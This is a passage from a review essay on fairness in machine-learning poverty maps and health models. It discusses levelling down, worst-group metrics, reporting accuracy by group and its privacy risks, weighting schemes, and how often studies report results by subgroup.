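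The damage varies a lot between applications. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite work on image recognition in which most fairness methods lowered average recall for every group. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) examined eight methods on 44 tasks using tabular data, such as predicting income or credit risk, and found that disadvantaged groups generally gained while advantaged groups lost. Depending on the method, recall rose substantially for the disadvantaged group in 22% to 88% of tasks and fell substantially for the advantaged group in 25% to 63%.

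Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found something closer to pure levelling down in US census data. Setting a separate decision threshold for each group to equalise error rates reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and in the worst-served combination of race and sex. A sensible auditor would reject most of the resulting models. Accuracy stayed within one point of the original model's in only 1.7% of the cases where the method narrowed a gap for race or sex.

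*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to deliver adverts more evenly across groups. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measured, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people in total saw adverts for opportunities, which the settlement did not prohibit.

Two remedies avoid penalising the better-served group. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest a minimum rate, such as finding at least 80% of cancers in every group. Lowering one group's rate from 95% to 80% does not help meet that minimum. Chen and colleagues applied the best-performing method only to the disadvantaged groups, which preserved the other groups' results and raised the share of people selected by about one percentage point. A screening programme with spare capacity could accommodate that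 increase, but an aid programme with money for only 60,000 people would have to take the extra places from people who would otherwise have been selected.

### Worst-group accuracy and relative improvement

Another option is to maximise accuracy for the worst-served group instead of aiming for equality. Making a model less accurate for the better-served group then never improves its score, but it can leave that score unchanged. For example, a model that is right for 95% of one group and 70% of the other has the same worst-group accuracy as one that is right for 70% of both, so choosing between them requires a second rule.

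Worst-group accuracy also ignores how much improvement is possible. If poverty is hard to predict in the countryside with any model, the rural figure will dominate the choice even when little can be done about it. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, therefore measure each group's progress from a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone, toward the best result that any model of the chosen type could achieve for that group:

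relative improvement = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

Suppose the baseline error is 1.0 in both city and countryside, and the lowest achievable error is 0.4 in the city and 0.8 in the countryside. A model with errors of 0.55 and 0.85 achieves 75% of the possible improvement in each. Han and colleagues choose the model that makes this percentage as high as possible for the group where it is lowest. They derive the rule from bargaining theory, treating the groups as parties who must agree on one model or get the baseline. If the baseline is one of the available models, the rule leaves no group worse off than under the baseline.

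Researchers tested the idea on 2018 census data for full-time workers, predicting income from one characteristic at a time. Fifty states, two ways of dividing workers (by sex or by race) and four characteristics gave 400 configurations. In only 27% of them was the possible improvement similar for both groups, within a ratio of 0.8 to 1.25. In 26%, the possible improvement for one group was more than twice that for the other.

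North Dakota was an extreme case, because age was about ten times as useful for predicting non-white workers' incomes as white workers' incomes. An existing method minimises the largest gap between any group's error and the lowest error achievable for that group. With this method, non-white workers got 82% of their possible improvement over the baseline, while white workers got −74%, meaning their predictions were worse than the baseline. With Han and colleagues' rule, both groups got 57%.

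The second result looks fairer, but if the possible improvement is 10 units for non-white workers and 1 unit for white workers, moving to 57% reduces accuracy by about 2.5 units for the average non-white worker and raises it by about 1.3 for the average white worker. People who care about the size of errors could reasonably prefer the first model. Relative improvement can also mislead in development work, because the "lowest achievable error" depends on the available inputs. If phone records contain little information about poor women because few of them own phones, a model could score well on relative improvement for women and still predict their poverty badly.

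### What does parity cost?

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue that common fairness rules often hurt the groups they are meant to protect. Their main example is diabetes screening. Using a US health survey of 18,000 people, they estimated each person's risk from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. Earlier medical research suggested that screening benefits people whose risk is above 1.5%.

If doctors screen everyone above that level, they miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Equalising the two rates at 0.7% would mean screening white patients with a risk above 0.9% and Asian patients only above 2.5%. Some white patients would then have tests that are not worth the trouble, and some Asian patients would go without tests they need. The original gap arose because more white patients had risks close to the threshold, not because the model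 served them badly.

Removing race from the model, another popular rule, also does harm. The model then underestimates the risk for Asian patients, and nearly 14% of them miss a screening expected to benefit them. About 9% of white patients are screened unnecessarily.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reached a much more encouraging conclusion. They studied four problems in which an organisation could help only a limited number of people or places:

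- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of jail in a Kansas county;
- housing inspections in San José, California;
- support for 10,000 pupils at risk of leaving school in El Salvador;
- help for 1,000 classroom funding requests on the US website DonorsChoose, a test on public data without the organisation's involvement.

Every unadjusted model had large gaps in recall between groups. In Kansas, for example, recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. Rodolfa and colleagues kept the total number of places fixed but gave each group its own cut-off, chosen on past data to equalise recall. When they applied the cut-offs to later data, the gaps shrank substantially. Precision, the share of selected cases that needed help, changed by less than one percentage point in all four settings.

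These findings are compatible because they concern different decisions. A health system can offer a diabetes test to everyone who would benefit, so changing the threshold for a whole group creates avoidable mistakes. A programme with 500 places and many more people in need will leave out somebody in need under any rule. Cases just above and just below the cut-off are also very similar. If 60% of the people who lose a place need help and 58% of those who replace them do, moving 50 places results in one fewer correct selection.

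Raising recall for Black residents in Kansas under a fixed quota meant lowering it for others. The harm is negligible for the programme as a whole, but not for the people who lose their places. Whether the change is right depends on why the original gap existed and on what the places are worth to each group, and precision doesn't show either.

Other examples with limited resources also show small losses in overall benefit. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated free rides to court for a population that was half Black and half white, where Black residents lived further from court on average. The most efficient allocation gave Black residents about 30% of rides and produced 730 extra court appearances. Giving them half the rides produced 710. Only 19% of 144 Americans surveyed about a similar choice preferred the most efficient option. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction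 in terms of subgroup net benefit*, a lung cancer programme could scan at most 3% of people. Shifting scans toward the most deprived fifth of the population changed that group's benefit about five times as much as the overall benefit.

The trade-off between fairness and accuracy may be larger in some poverty programmes. Rodolfa and colleagues expect this where the budget covers more people or where the inputs are much less informative for one group. The Salvadoran programme they studied could support about 3% of pupils, while the rural phase of Togo's cash programme could pay 29% of registrants. Poverty maps can also differ greatly in how well they rank urban and rural places.

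### Fair predictions and fair decisions

A model that is never wrong can still serve an unfair policy. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, describes a company that promotes the employees it expects to be most profitable. Its algorithm passes over a Black woman because she is likely to have children and a Black man because he may have to care for elderly relatives. If these forecasts are right, the algorithm will pass many fairness tests. Kasy argues that such tests leave the decision-maker's goal unexamined, and that researchers should instead ask how the decisions affect people's welfare, especially that of people who are worse off.

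Judging whether an aid model is fair means looking at who bears the errors as well as how many there are. Suppose a model misses 20% of poor households in each of two regions. In one region, the missed households live on $1.80 a day, just below the poverty line, and in the other they live on $0.90. Accuracy and exclusion error can be identical in the two regions, but the errors do far more harm in the second.

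Equal accuracy also means little if the reference measure is biased. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite research by Obermeyer and others on systems that use the cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness. People with poor access to care cost less than equally ill people with better access, so such a system underestimates their needs. A test against recorded costs would not detect this, because the predictions and the recorded costs share the same error.

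Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed a patient with diabetes, then checked it against a better measure that also included blood tests. The model underestimated risk in every group, but more so for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may see doctors less often. Including race and ethnicity in the model did not solve this.

Suppose two groups each include 100 people with diabetes, and doctors have diagnosed 90 in the first group and 60 in the second. Judged against those diagnoses, a model that reproduces them perfectly is 100% accurate for both groups, yet it misses 10 people with diabetes in the first and 40 in the second. Similarly, a model judged against a wealth index that leaves out livestock could look accurate for herders while underestimating their wealth. Collecting a better measure, such as consumption, for a sample of each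 group can reveal such errors.

### Responding to a gap

Since gaps have different causes, the size of a gap alone doesn't show what to do about it. A few further checks can narrow the options.

| What the analyst finds | Likely cause | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| The reference measure is less reliable for one group | Biased or noisy measurement | Improve the measure before changing the model |
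| The group's accuracy keeps rising as its training data increase | Too few examples | Survey more of the group |
| Similar inputs go with different outcomes in different groups | The relationship differs | Add group membership to the model, or train separate models |
| Matching the inputs removes the gap, and neither more data nor other models help | The inputs reveal little about the group | Find better inputs, or accept the gap |
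| Matching the true outcome removes the gap | Poverty is more common in one group | Compare exclusion and inclusion errors instead of share correct |

Collecting more data, the most common suggestion, doesn't always work. Soman and colleagues simulated data collection using Togo's household survey and phone records. Starting with a small training set, they repeatedly added households and retrained the model, up to 3,446 households. Some strategies for choosing which households to add favoured those whose poverty the model was least certain about. Others favoured regions with the lowest accuracy, the largest squared error or the worst selection errors. They ran each strategy 50 times and compared it with choosing households at random.

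None of the strategies meaningfully changed overall accuracy or the results for the worst-served region. One raised precision by about 1% but lowered recall. This may be because phone use relates to poverty in much the same way across Togo, so an interview in one region also improves predictions in the others. Soman and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also assumed that every interview costs the same, which is realistic for phone surveys but not for visits to remote villages.

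Betti, Sanni and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping on a Budget*, included travel costs and found larger benefits from choosing locations carefully. They began with surveys that covered only part of a country and asked where to spend a small additional budget. Their method scores a possible set of locations before anyone collects the data:

score = −λ Σ γ / √n − (1 − λ) / √N.

Here n is the number of surveyed places in a group, γ is the group's share of the population, N is the total number of surveyed places, and λ sets the balance between covering all groups and collecting as much data as possible. The groups can be administrative regions or sets of similar satellite images. Because of the square root, the first places surveyed in a group matter most. Adding 75 places to a group that has 25 lowers 1/√n from 0.20 to 0.10, while adding 75 to a group that has 400 lowers it only from 0.050 to 0.046.

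The initial data for consumption in India came from 10 of 28 states and gave an R² of just 0.13. The table shows the average R² after spending another 2,000 cost units in different ways.

| How the extra budget was spent | R² |
|---|---|
| More places in the states already surveyed | 0.18 |
| As many places as possible | 0.16 |
| Randomly chosen clusters across the country | 0.29 |
| Balanced coverage of similar types of image | 0.28 |
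| Balanced coverage of states | 0.33 |

Spreading the survey out clearly helped, but the optimised method was only slightly better than random clusters, and in many of the other tests the differences between methods were within one standard deviation. Betti and colleagues did not report accuracy by group, so their results don't show whether the worst-served areas gained. The score also weights groups by population, so a government concerned about a small, badly mapped region would need to give that region more weight.

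The Indian and Togolese results are consistent if coverage matters more than fine-tuning, since Togo's survey already included every region, while the Indian one had left out most states. It therefore makes sense to check first whether a group is missing from the training data, because extra interviews are likely to help less if it is already well represented. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues add that the choice depends on how similar the groups are. If inputs and outcomes are related in the same way everywhere, cheap interviews in accessible places may help everyone, but a group with unusual patterns needs its own data.

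Sometimes no affordable data or model will make the map equally accurate everywhere. A ministry could still avoid disadvantaging people in the less accurate areas by using the map only where it works well and spending the money saved on household interviews elsewhere.

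## What is gained and lost by reporting accuracy group by group?

A ministry can restrict a poverty map to the places where it works well only if someone has reported which places those are. A single accuracy figure can't show this, but it has advantages. Reporting results by group also has drawbacks, some of which affect the groups themselves.

### What a single figure does well

A single overall accuracy figure uses every test case, so it is less noisy than the group results. If an analyst splits the cases equally among ten groups, each group's standard error is about three times the overall one.

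A single figure also makes it easy to choose between models. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, distinguish two reasons for testing. Researchers who develop learning methods want to know which method is better, and a single score can rank the methods. People deciding whether to use a particular model need to predict what will happen when it is used, which depends on the kinds of errors it makes and whom they affect.

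Papers that report R² are less comparable than they seem. R² gives them a common scale, but Tan and colleagues found no uniform way of evaluating poverty maps. Studies predict different outcomes for areas of different sizes and check their predictions against different data, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better model. Group results are even harder to compare, since "rural" may mean something different in each country.

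A good overall figure can also hide serious failures. The model that Algama and colleagues tested in Sri Lanka found 83% of the poorest quarter of the country's divisions. When they left one province at a time out of the training data, recall in the omitted province ranged from 94% in the Western Province to 46% in the Northern Province. The provincial test was harder, but a reader who saw only the 83% could not tell that results varied this much between provinces.

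### What group results add, and what they cost

Group results show who bears the errors and whether a map suits a programme confined to cities or villages. A national figure tends to overstate how well the map suits such a programme. Group results can also point to a cause. Tan and colleagues cite research in which models trained on households headed by women were less accurate than models trained on households headed by men, partly because surveys included fewer households headed by women. But the best achievable accuracy often differs between groups, as Pfohl and colleagues showed, so a gap does not prove a fault.

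Readers who have each group's accuracy and size can calculate the overall accuracy themselves, but they can't work back from the overall figure to the groups. (R² and rank correlation are exceptions, so a report has to give the national value separately.)

Apart from the extra noise, the most obvious drawback is length. Two types of settlement, five wealth groups and nine provinces make 16 groups. Reporting four measures for each group, along with the two ends of each measure's interval, takes 192 numbers. Crossing the three classifications produces 90 groups and 1,080 numbers, which few officials will read.

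Long lists of results also make selective reporting easier. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares this with p-hacking, in which researchers run many analyses and publish only those that gave the result they wanted. A developer can calculate many fairness measures and report only the favourable ones, or add and drop attributes until the model looks fair. A critic could do the same to make a model look unfair. Publishing the list of groups and measures before the test makes both harder.

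Reporting accuracy for small groups can reveal private information. If a report states that a model missed all four poor households of one ethnic group in a village, the neighbours can work out which families are poor. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (2022) describes a less obvious risk. Some developers are not allowed to see people's race or gender but can ask a compliance team how their model performs for each group. A developer could learn one person's group by submitting two sets of predictions that differ only for that person. If a group's reported selection rate changes, the person belongs to that group.

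More efficient attacks can identify every member of a small group using a number of queries proportional to N log(n/N), where N is the size of the smallest group and n is the size of the test set. For 20 people in a test set of 10,000, this expression is about 124, so the attack may need far fewer queries than checking people one at a time.

Publishing results can also stigmatise a community, a risk Algama and colleagues raise for area profiles. If a table shows that a map overestimates the wealth of one ethnic group, readers also learn that the group is poorer than the map suggests.

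The categories may be contested. Barocas and colleagues point out that race and gender are social categories, and inferring them from appearance can be inaccurate and demeaning. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, warn that collecting demographic data can expand surveillance in the name of fairness and misrepresent what belonging to a group means. An official table with a fixed list of ethnic groups may also strengthen the idea that everyone belongs to exactly one of them.

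OHCHR's *Human Rights-Based Approach to Data*, a presentation from the UN human rights office, includes the freedom not to state one's identity. This can bias the statistics, because people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer. The freedom is easier to respect in a census than in phone records, which companies collect for other purposes. According to a 2025 study on Indigenous peoples' data for the United Nations, expectations about self-identification can't be the same for every kind of data.

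Privacy objections to reporting accuracy by group are much stronger for some groups than for others. Reporting accuracy separately for cities and the countryside reveals almost nothing about any individual, so privacy is a poor reason to leave it out. For a small ethnic or religious minority, the privacy risk may outweigh the benefit of reporting.

### Choices that change the conclusion

Barocas and colleagues set out the decisions behind any disaggregated evaluation, starting with its purpose. A confirmatory evaluation tests a hypothesis stated in advance and has to account for other factors that affect accuracy. An exploratory evaluation looks for possible problems. Most well-known evaluations are exploratory.

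Evaluators also decide who takes part in the evaluation. Developers know how their system works and can test its components, while outsiders are more credible but often see only its outputs. The people in the data may not want an evaluation, which raises the question of who gets to decide whether it goes ahead. The evaluators then choose the groups, the test data and the measure, and decide how to present and share the results. Three examples show how much these choices matter.

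A gap in accuracy between groups may come from the test data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that face recognition systems failed to match photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. The institute noted that the time between the two photographs also differed between groups, which might explain the gap. A poverty map could have the same problem. If a country's rural survey is seven years older than its urban one, a map made from recent images may look less accurate in the countryside only because the villages have changed since the survey.

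A model can perform equally well across groups by one measure but not by another. Sutariya and Petersen tested a model that reads chest X-rays and found that the share of patients with a disease whom it wrongly labelled as healthy differed significantly between racial groups. The area under the curve, which covers all possible thresholds, did not. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but using the same threshold for everyone produced different error rates. These results suggest examining the threshold before collecting more X-rays.

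How large a gap between groups looks depends on how the error rates are presented. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a system that misses 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people. The gap is only 9 percentage points, but a non-binary person is ten times as likely to be missed. Reporting the share of people found, 99% and 90%, would make the difference look even smaller. In an aid programme with 10,000 eligible people in each group, the system would miss 100 women and 1,000 non-binary people.

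### Whose average?

An average over groups requires a weight for each group, and the choice of weights determines what the average measures. In the invented country below, accuracy is the share of estimates that fall within 10 index points of the survey value. A region's need is its share of the poverty gap, the total amount by which poor people's consumption falls short of the poverty line.

| Region | Share of population | Share of need | Model A | Model B |
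|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital region | 60% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Plains | 30% | 60% | 70% | 68% |
| Highlands | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| **Average weighted by population** | | | **80%** | **76%** |
| **Average with equal weights** | | | **70%** | **76%** |
| **Average weighted by need** | | | **66%** | **73%** |

Model A is better for the average resident, while Model B is better for the average region and for the places where most of the poverty is. The equal-weighted and need-weighted averages can also disagree. If the highlands were a tourist area with 5% of the need, the capital region had 30% and the plains had 65%, the need-weighted average would be higher for A, at 75% to 72%. The equal-weighted average would still be higher for B, so weighting every group equally does not necessarily give priority to the poor.

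*Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) turns the choice between population and equal weights into a sliding scale. It makes each language's weight proportional to

(number of speakers)^τ.

The formula counts every speaker equally at τ = 1 and every language equally at τ = 0. When applied to the populations of the three regions, it gives Models A and B the same average at a τ of about 0.54. Model A is the better choice at higher values of τ, which put more weight on individuals, and Model B is better at lower values, which put more weight on regions.

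Weighting by need requires a judgement about how much more a very poor person's loss matters than a less poor person's. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) instead estimates which priorities would explain how an existing programme chose its recipients. A ministry could use such estimates to check whether its stated priorities match its decisions.

Often nobody chose the weights deliberately. Recall for areas, for example, counts every area equally, regardless of population. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, found a similar problem in LMArena, a website that ranks language models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. About 30% of the questions concerned software or AI, so the overall ranking partly reflects the needs of programmers. The researchers built a tool that lets users choose their own weights and see how the ranking changes.

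Giving each group equal weight doesn't always change how models rank. *GENEB* (2026) compared 40 models on 100 genomics tasks in 13 categories. The ranking was almost the same whether tasks or categories were weighted equally, with a rank correlation of 0.988. The models that moved most were specialised ones that did well in some categories and badly in others. Even when the ranking is stable, an average can hide a weak result. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a model correctly classifies 80 of 100 cases, but its recall is only 50% in one of the three classes.

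### Between one figure and a full breakdown

Several forms of reporting keep some of the advantages of each approach.

| Form of reporting | What it preserves | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Overall figure and worst group | An easy comparison between models, including how badly each can do | Results for the other groups; whether errors are too high or too low |
| Overall figure and a measure of evenness | The average and the spread, in two numbers | Which groups do badly |
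| Gap with an interval | The size of the difference and its uncertainty | The level of accuracy: 95% and 90% give the same gap as 55% and 50% |
| Error plotted against wealth | Where on the wealth scale the errors occur | Differences between groups that are equally wealthy |
| Released predictions | The chance to check groups that the researchers did not consider | Any problem that nobody has the data or time to look for |
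| Restricted access to small groups | Detailed results for approved auditors | Those results from the public, including the people concerned |

The poverty task in *WILDS* reports only the lower of the urban and rural correlations. This works well for comparing methods, but a ministry would also need to know which of the two it was.

*GlobalBench* (2023) separately reports how well language technology serves its users overall and how evenly it performs across languages. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) measures evenness with the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, which is zero when performance is the same in every language. A system that is equally bad in every language also scores zero, so the coefficient means little without the average performance.

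Plots can show patterns that group averages don't. Algama and colleagues plotted a rolling average of the error against how much a division contrasted with its neighbours. The error stayed around 0.50 to 0.55 among divisions similar to their neighbours and reached about 0.80 among those that contrasted most, a much larger gap than the 10.8% difference between group averages. A plot of error against wealth should also show the shrinkage expected from any model.

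When researchers release their predictions, others can choose which groups to compare. Chi and colleagues published their wealth estimates and checked them against separate census data on 27 million people in 15 countries. Anyone with another survey can make a similar check. For surveyed places, researchers should release predictions from a model trained without data from those places.

Restricting access to data protects people but limits who can repeat a test. To prevent misuse, Buolamwini and Gebru made their Gender Shades photographs available only for non-commercial research. Companies that wanted to test their own products therefore had to build a similar set and could not reproduce the original exactly. For phone data, Algama and colleagues suggest that the operator host the analysis and review the results before they leave its system.

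### A specimen table

The table below uses invented data for a map made from satellite images and phone records. A programme will pay the fifth of places that the map ranks poorest. Coverage is the share of places with enough phone data for a prediction. Squared and signed error use a wealth scale with a national standard deviation of 1. Exclusion error covers only places in the country's poorest fifth that have a prediction. Brackets show 95% intervals.

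| Group | Places tested | Coverage | Squared error | Signed error | Rank correlation | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All places | 1,000 | 92% | 0.29 (0.26 to 0.31) | 0.00 (−0.03 to +0.03) | 0.83 (0.81 to 0.85) | 84 of 200, 42% (35% to 49%) |
| Towns and cities | 400 | 99% | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | 0.73 (0.67 to 0.78) | 9 of 13, 69% (42% to 87%) |
| Accessible villages | 480 | 94% | 0.20 (0.17 to 0.23) | 0.00 (−0.04 to +0.04) | 0.69 (0.63 to 0.74) | 39 of 126, 31% (24% to 39%) |
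| Remote villages | 120 | 70% | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.50) | +0.30 (+0.20 to +0.40) | 0.32 (0.14 to 0.48) | 36 of 61, 59% (47% to 70%) |

A ministry planning the national programme should start with exclusion error. The programme would miss 59% of the poorest remote villages and 31% of the poorest accessible ones, and the intervals for the two figures don't overlap. One reason may be that the map makes remote villages look richer than they are, as its signed error shows. Subtracting 0.30 from the predictions for those villages would send more money to remote areas. But the map would still do badly at identifying which remote villages are poorest, because its rank correlation among them is 0.32.

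The ministry could instead pay all 120 remote villages and use the map to choose the other 80 places. If wealth in each group follows a bell curve, this plan would reach about 117 of the 200 poorest places, compared with 116 using the map alone. Overall exclusion error would hardly change, but it would fall to zero in the remote villages and rise from 31% to about 57% in the accessible ones.

The original plan looks worse for remote areas once coverage is counted. The map has no prediction for 30% of remote villages, so they would receive nothing. If those villages are poor as often as other remote villages, the programme would miss about 71% of all the poorest remote villages.

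For a programme confined to cities, the ministry should ask how many of the poorest fifth of urban places the map identifies, which the analysts could measure on 80 places. The 69% is the wrong figure to use because it concerns the 13 urban places in the country's poorest fifth, and its interval runs from 42% to 87%. The urban rank correlation of 0.73 is encouraging. Squared error is higher in cities than in accessible villages, but wealth also varies more in cities, so larger errors affect the ranking less.

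If the remote villages belonged to a small minority, the ministry might want to leave out their row. That alone would not protect them, because anyone who knew the group sizes could recover the missing squared error from the other rows:

(0.29 − 0.40 × 0.36 − 0.48 × 0.20) / 0.12 ≈ 0.42.

The true figure is 0.40, and the difference is due to rounding. To keep the result private, the ministry would have to withhold a second row or merge the remote villages with another group.

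## How often is accuracy reported by group, and what do standards require?

Few published studies include a table like the specimen above. The best counts come from health research, but reviews often merge three practices that give readers different information. A study may state that 40% of its test patients were women. It may report that the model was right for 84% of the women and 90% of the men. It may also compute a fairness measure, such as the gap of 6 percentage points or a test of equalised odds. Readers can't tell from the makeup of the data how accurate the model was for each group. Accuracy by group and fairness measures are more closely related, since readers can calculate the gap from the two accuracy figures.

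### Counts from health research

The counts come from journal articles and from the summaries that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes when it clears a medical device. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 studies that tested commercial radiology software. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) and *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) use the FDA summaries for nearly the same set of devices. *Machine Learning and Public Health* (Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab, 2025) examines Dutch public-health studies. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) covers highly cited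 papers on models that predict cardiovascular disease or severe COVID-19.

| Review | Material | Who is in the data | Accuracy by group | Fairness measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walston and colleagues | 545 studies of radiology software | 392 (72%) give numbers by sex, age or race | 83 (15%) | No count |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 US-cleared devices | 31 (4.5%) give demographic characteristics | 60 (8.7%) | No count |
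| Muralidharan and colleagues | 692 US-cleared devices | 25 (3.6%) give race or ethnicity; 6 (0.9%) give socioeconomic data | No count | No count |
| Altamirano and colleagues | 35 Dutch public-health studies | 5 (14%) mention sensitive attributes | 0 | 0 |
| *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* | 45 clinical risk papers | 24 (53%) have data on race or ethnicity | No count | 0 |

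Muralidharan and colleagues found some demographic information in 153 device summaries (22.1%), while Lin and colleagues found it in only 31, probably because the second count covers only race or ethnicity. Lin and colleagues sorted all 31 by the share of participants from racial or ethnic minorities, and 31 is close to the 25 summaries in which Muralidharan and colleagues found race or ethnicity. This would also explain how more devices could have results by group (60) than a description of the participants (31). Of those 60 devices, 49 had results by sex and 37 by age, but only 17 by race or ethnicity.

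Muralidharan and colleagues found no socioeconomic data for 99.1% of the devices they examined, and the breakdowns that Lin and colleagues list don't include income or place of residence.

The Dutch figure comes from a small sample that is not exhaustive, because the reviewers screened only the top results of two Google Scholar searches. Altamirano and colleagues scored 30 of the 35 studies as not mentioning sensitive attributes, such as ethnicity, disability or migration background. But they also say that many of the studies collected sociodemographic data or split their data by sex, so the data needed to compare groups often existed. No study compared the model's errors between groups, although 23 described their sampling and missing data in moderate or extensive detail.

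### Describing patients and testing the model on them

The radiology review shows the difference between these two practices most clearly, because it counts both for each characteristic.

| Characteristic | Studies giving patient numbers by group | Studies giving performance by group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 of 453 (81%) | 62 of 453 (14%) |
| Age | 79 of 545 (14%) | 67 of 545 (12%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 (8%) | 9 of 545 (2%) |

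The first row leaves out 92 studies of sex-specific conditions. The figure for age in the middle column is low partly because the review counted only studies that gave patient numbers for at least two age groups, which excluded those that gave only the average age. Of the 67 studies that reported performance by age, 27 didn't give the number of patients in each age group, so readers can't work out the margin of error.

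Walston and colleagues also calculate how low a group's recall could be, given the overall recall and the group's share of patients. One much-tested chest X-ray product had an average recall of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients, so recall for women could have been as low as 66%. For Asian patients, typically 14% of a test set, it could have been zero. The calculation should strictly use each group's share of the patients who have the disease, which may differ from its share of all patients. This product was better documented than most, with results for at least one kind of group in 16 of its 34 studies.

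Manufacturers sometimes break results down by technical factors. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined products approved in Japan, apparently about 20 of them. Manufacturers reported performance by scanner brand for three products, but did not report it by age, sex or ethnicity for any. One system for detecting lung nodules had a recall of 65% on one manufacturer's equipment and 69% on another's.

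Some published counts don't show how often accuracy was reported by group. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found information on "sex subgroups" for 145 of 505 devices with a clinical study, and on age subgroups for 117. They don't make clear whether this means the number of women and men or the device's performance for each. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* gives a single count, 8 of 121, for studies that either reported performance by group or tried to reduce bias, so a study could be among the eight without reporting any group's accuracy. At least one of the eight reported results by homelessness and by the socioeconomic status of the patient's neighbourhood, which most medical research doesn't do.

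A 2022 study by Hutchinson and colleagues found the same pattern at machine learning conferences. They read 200 papers on language and vision published between 2017 and 2021, of which 195 evaluated a model. They describe results by group as rare, without giving an exact count, and fairness analyses as absent. Only 26 of the 195 papers reported error bars or any other measure of variation, so most gave even their overall results without a margin of error.

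### Why a count of zero can mislead

None of the 45 clinical risk papers evaluated a fairness metric, but *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* describes comparisons of performance across groups such as sex or race as "somewhat common". The papers rarely discussed what the differences meant for fairness. Eight of the 45 used separate models for women and men, but this doesn't show how accurate the models are for either group.

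Whether a paper reports a fairness metric depends on how the term is defined. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) found 63 fairness metrics in 42 papers. Their list includes the gap in overall accuracy, so by their definition a paper computes a fairness metric when it subtracts one group's accuracy from another's, but not when it only reports the two figures side by side. The review doesn't count how often studies use these metrics.

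One possible reason for the zeros is that researchers have 63 metrics to choose from and little guidance on which to use. Only 19 were designed for health care, and only one measures whether using the model would benefit patients in each group. Matos and colleagues consider many of the others unsuitable or insufficiently tested for clinical use.

Studies can avoid much of this difficulty by publishing the true and false positives and negatives for each group, such as women and men. Readers can then calculate most of the 26 metrics that compare yes-or-no predictions with real outcomes, which they can't do if a study publishes only one chosen metric.

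### Poverty-mapping studies

We know of no comparable count for poverty mapping. The ten studies below are examples, not a survey. Most were chosen because they looked at accuracy for particular groups, so the table probably makes such reporting look more common than it is. A dash means that we know of no breakdown by group, although a supplement may contain one.

| Study | Urban and rural | Wealth level | Demographic group |
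|---|---|---|---|
| *WILDS* (2020) | Only the lower of the two correlations | – | – |
| Yeh and colleagues (2020) | Accuracy within each | – | – |
| Chi and colleagues (2021) | Accuracy within each | – | – |
| Kondmann and Zhu (2021) | – | – | Signed error by villages' caste and tribal make-up |
| Aiken and colleagues (2022), Togo | – | – | Errors by gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics of the household head |
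| Aiken and colleagues (2023), ten countries | Rank correlation, recall and signed error | – | – |
| Pettersson and colleagues (2025), Africa | – | Shrinkage along the wealth scale | – |
| Algama and colleagues (2026), Sri Lanka | Rank correlation within each | – | – |
| Pettersson and colleagues (2026), Africa | – | Error rates above and below a poverty line | – |
| Ru and colleagues (2026), East Africa | Direction of error in rural areas | Direction of error in poor areas | – |

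Six of the ten give some result by urban or rural location, three by wealth and two by demographic group. None is known to give all three. Location is the easiest breakdown because household surveys usually include an urban or rural label. Both demographic comparisons needed additional data. Aiken and colleagues had predictions for individual phone subscribers, and Kondmann and Zhu had each village's caste and tribal make-up.

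Even when a study reports a result for a group, that result may not give a ministry what it needs. For example, the direction of the rural errors in the study by Ru and colleagues doesn't show how well a map ranks villages.

### What the standards require

Model cards are the most general of the four standards considered here. Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019 as short documents to accompany a trained model. A card states what the model is for, which groups or conditions might affect its performance, how its developers tested it and on what data. It should give results for each of those groups and for combinations of them, such as older women. The format suits any kind of model, including a poverty map, but it is voluntary, and developers choose the groups.

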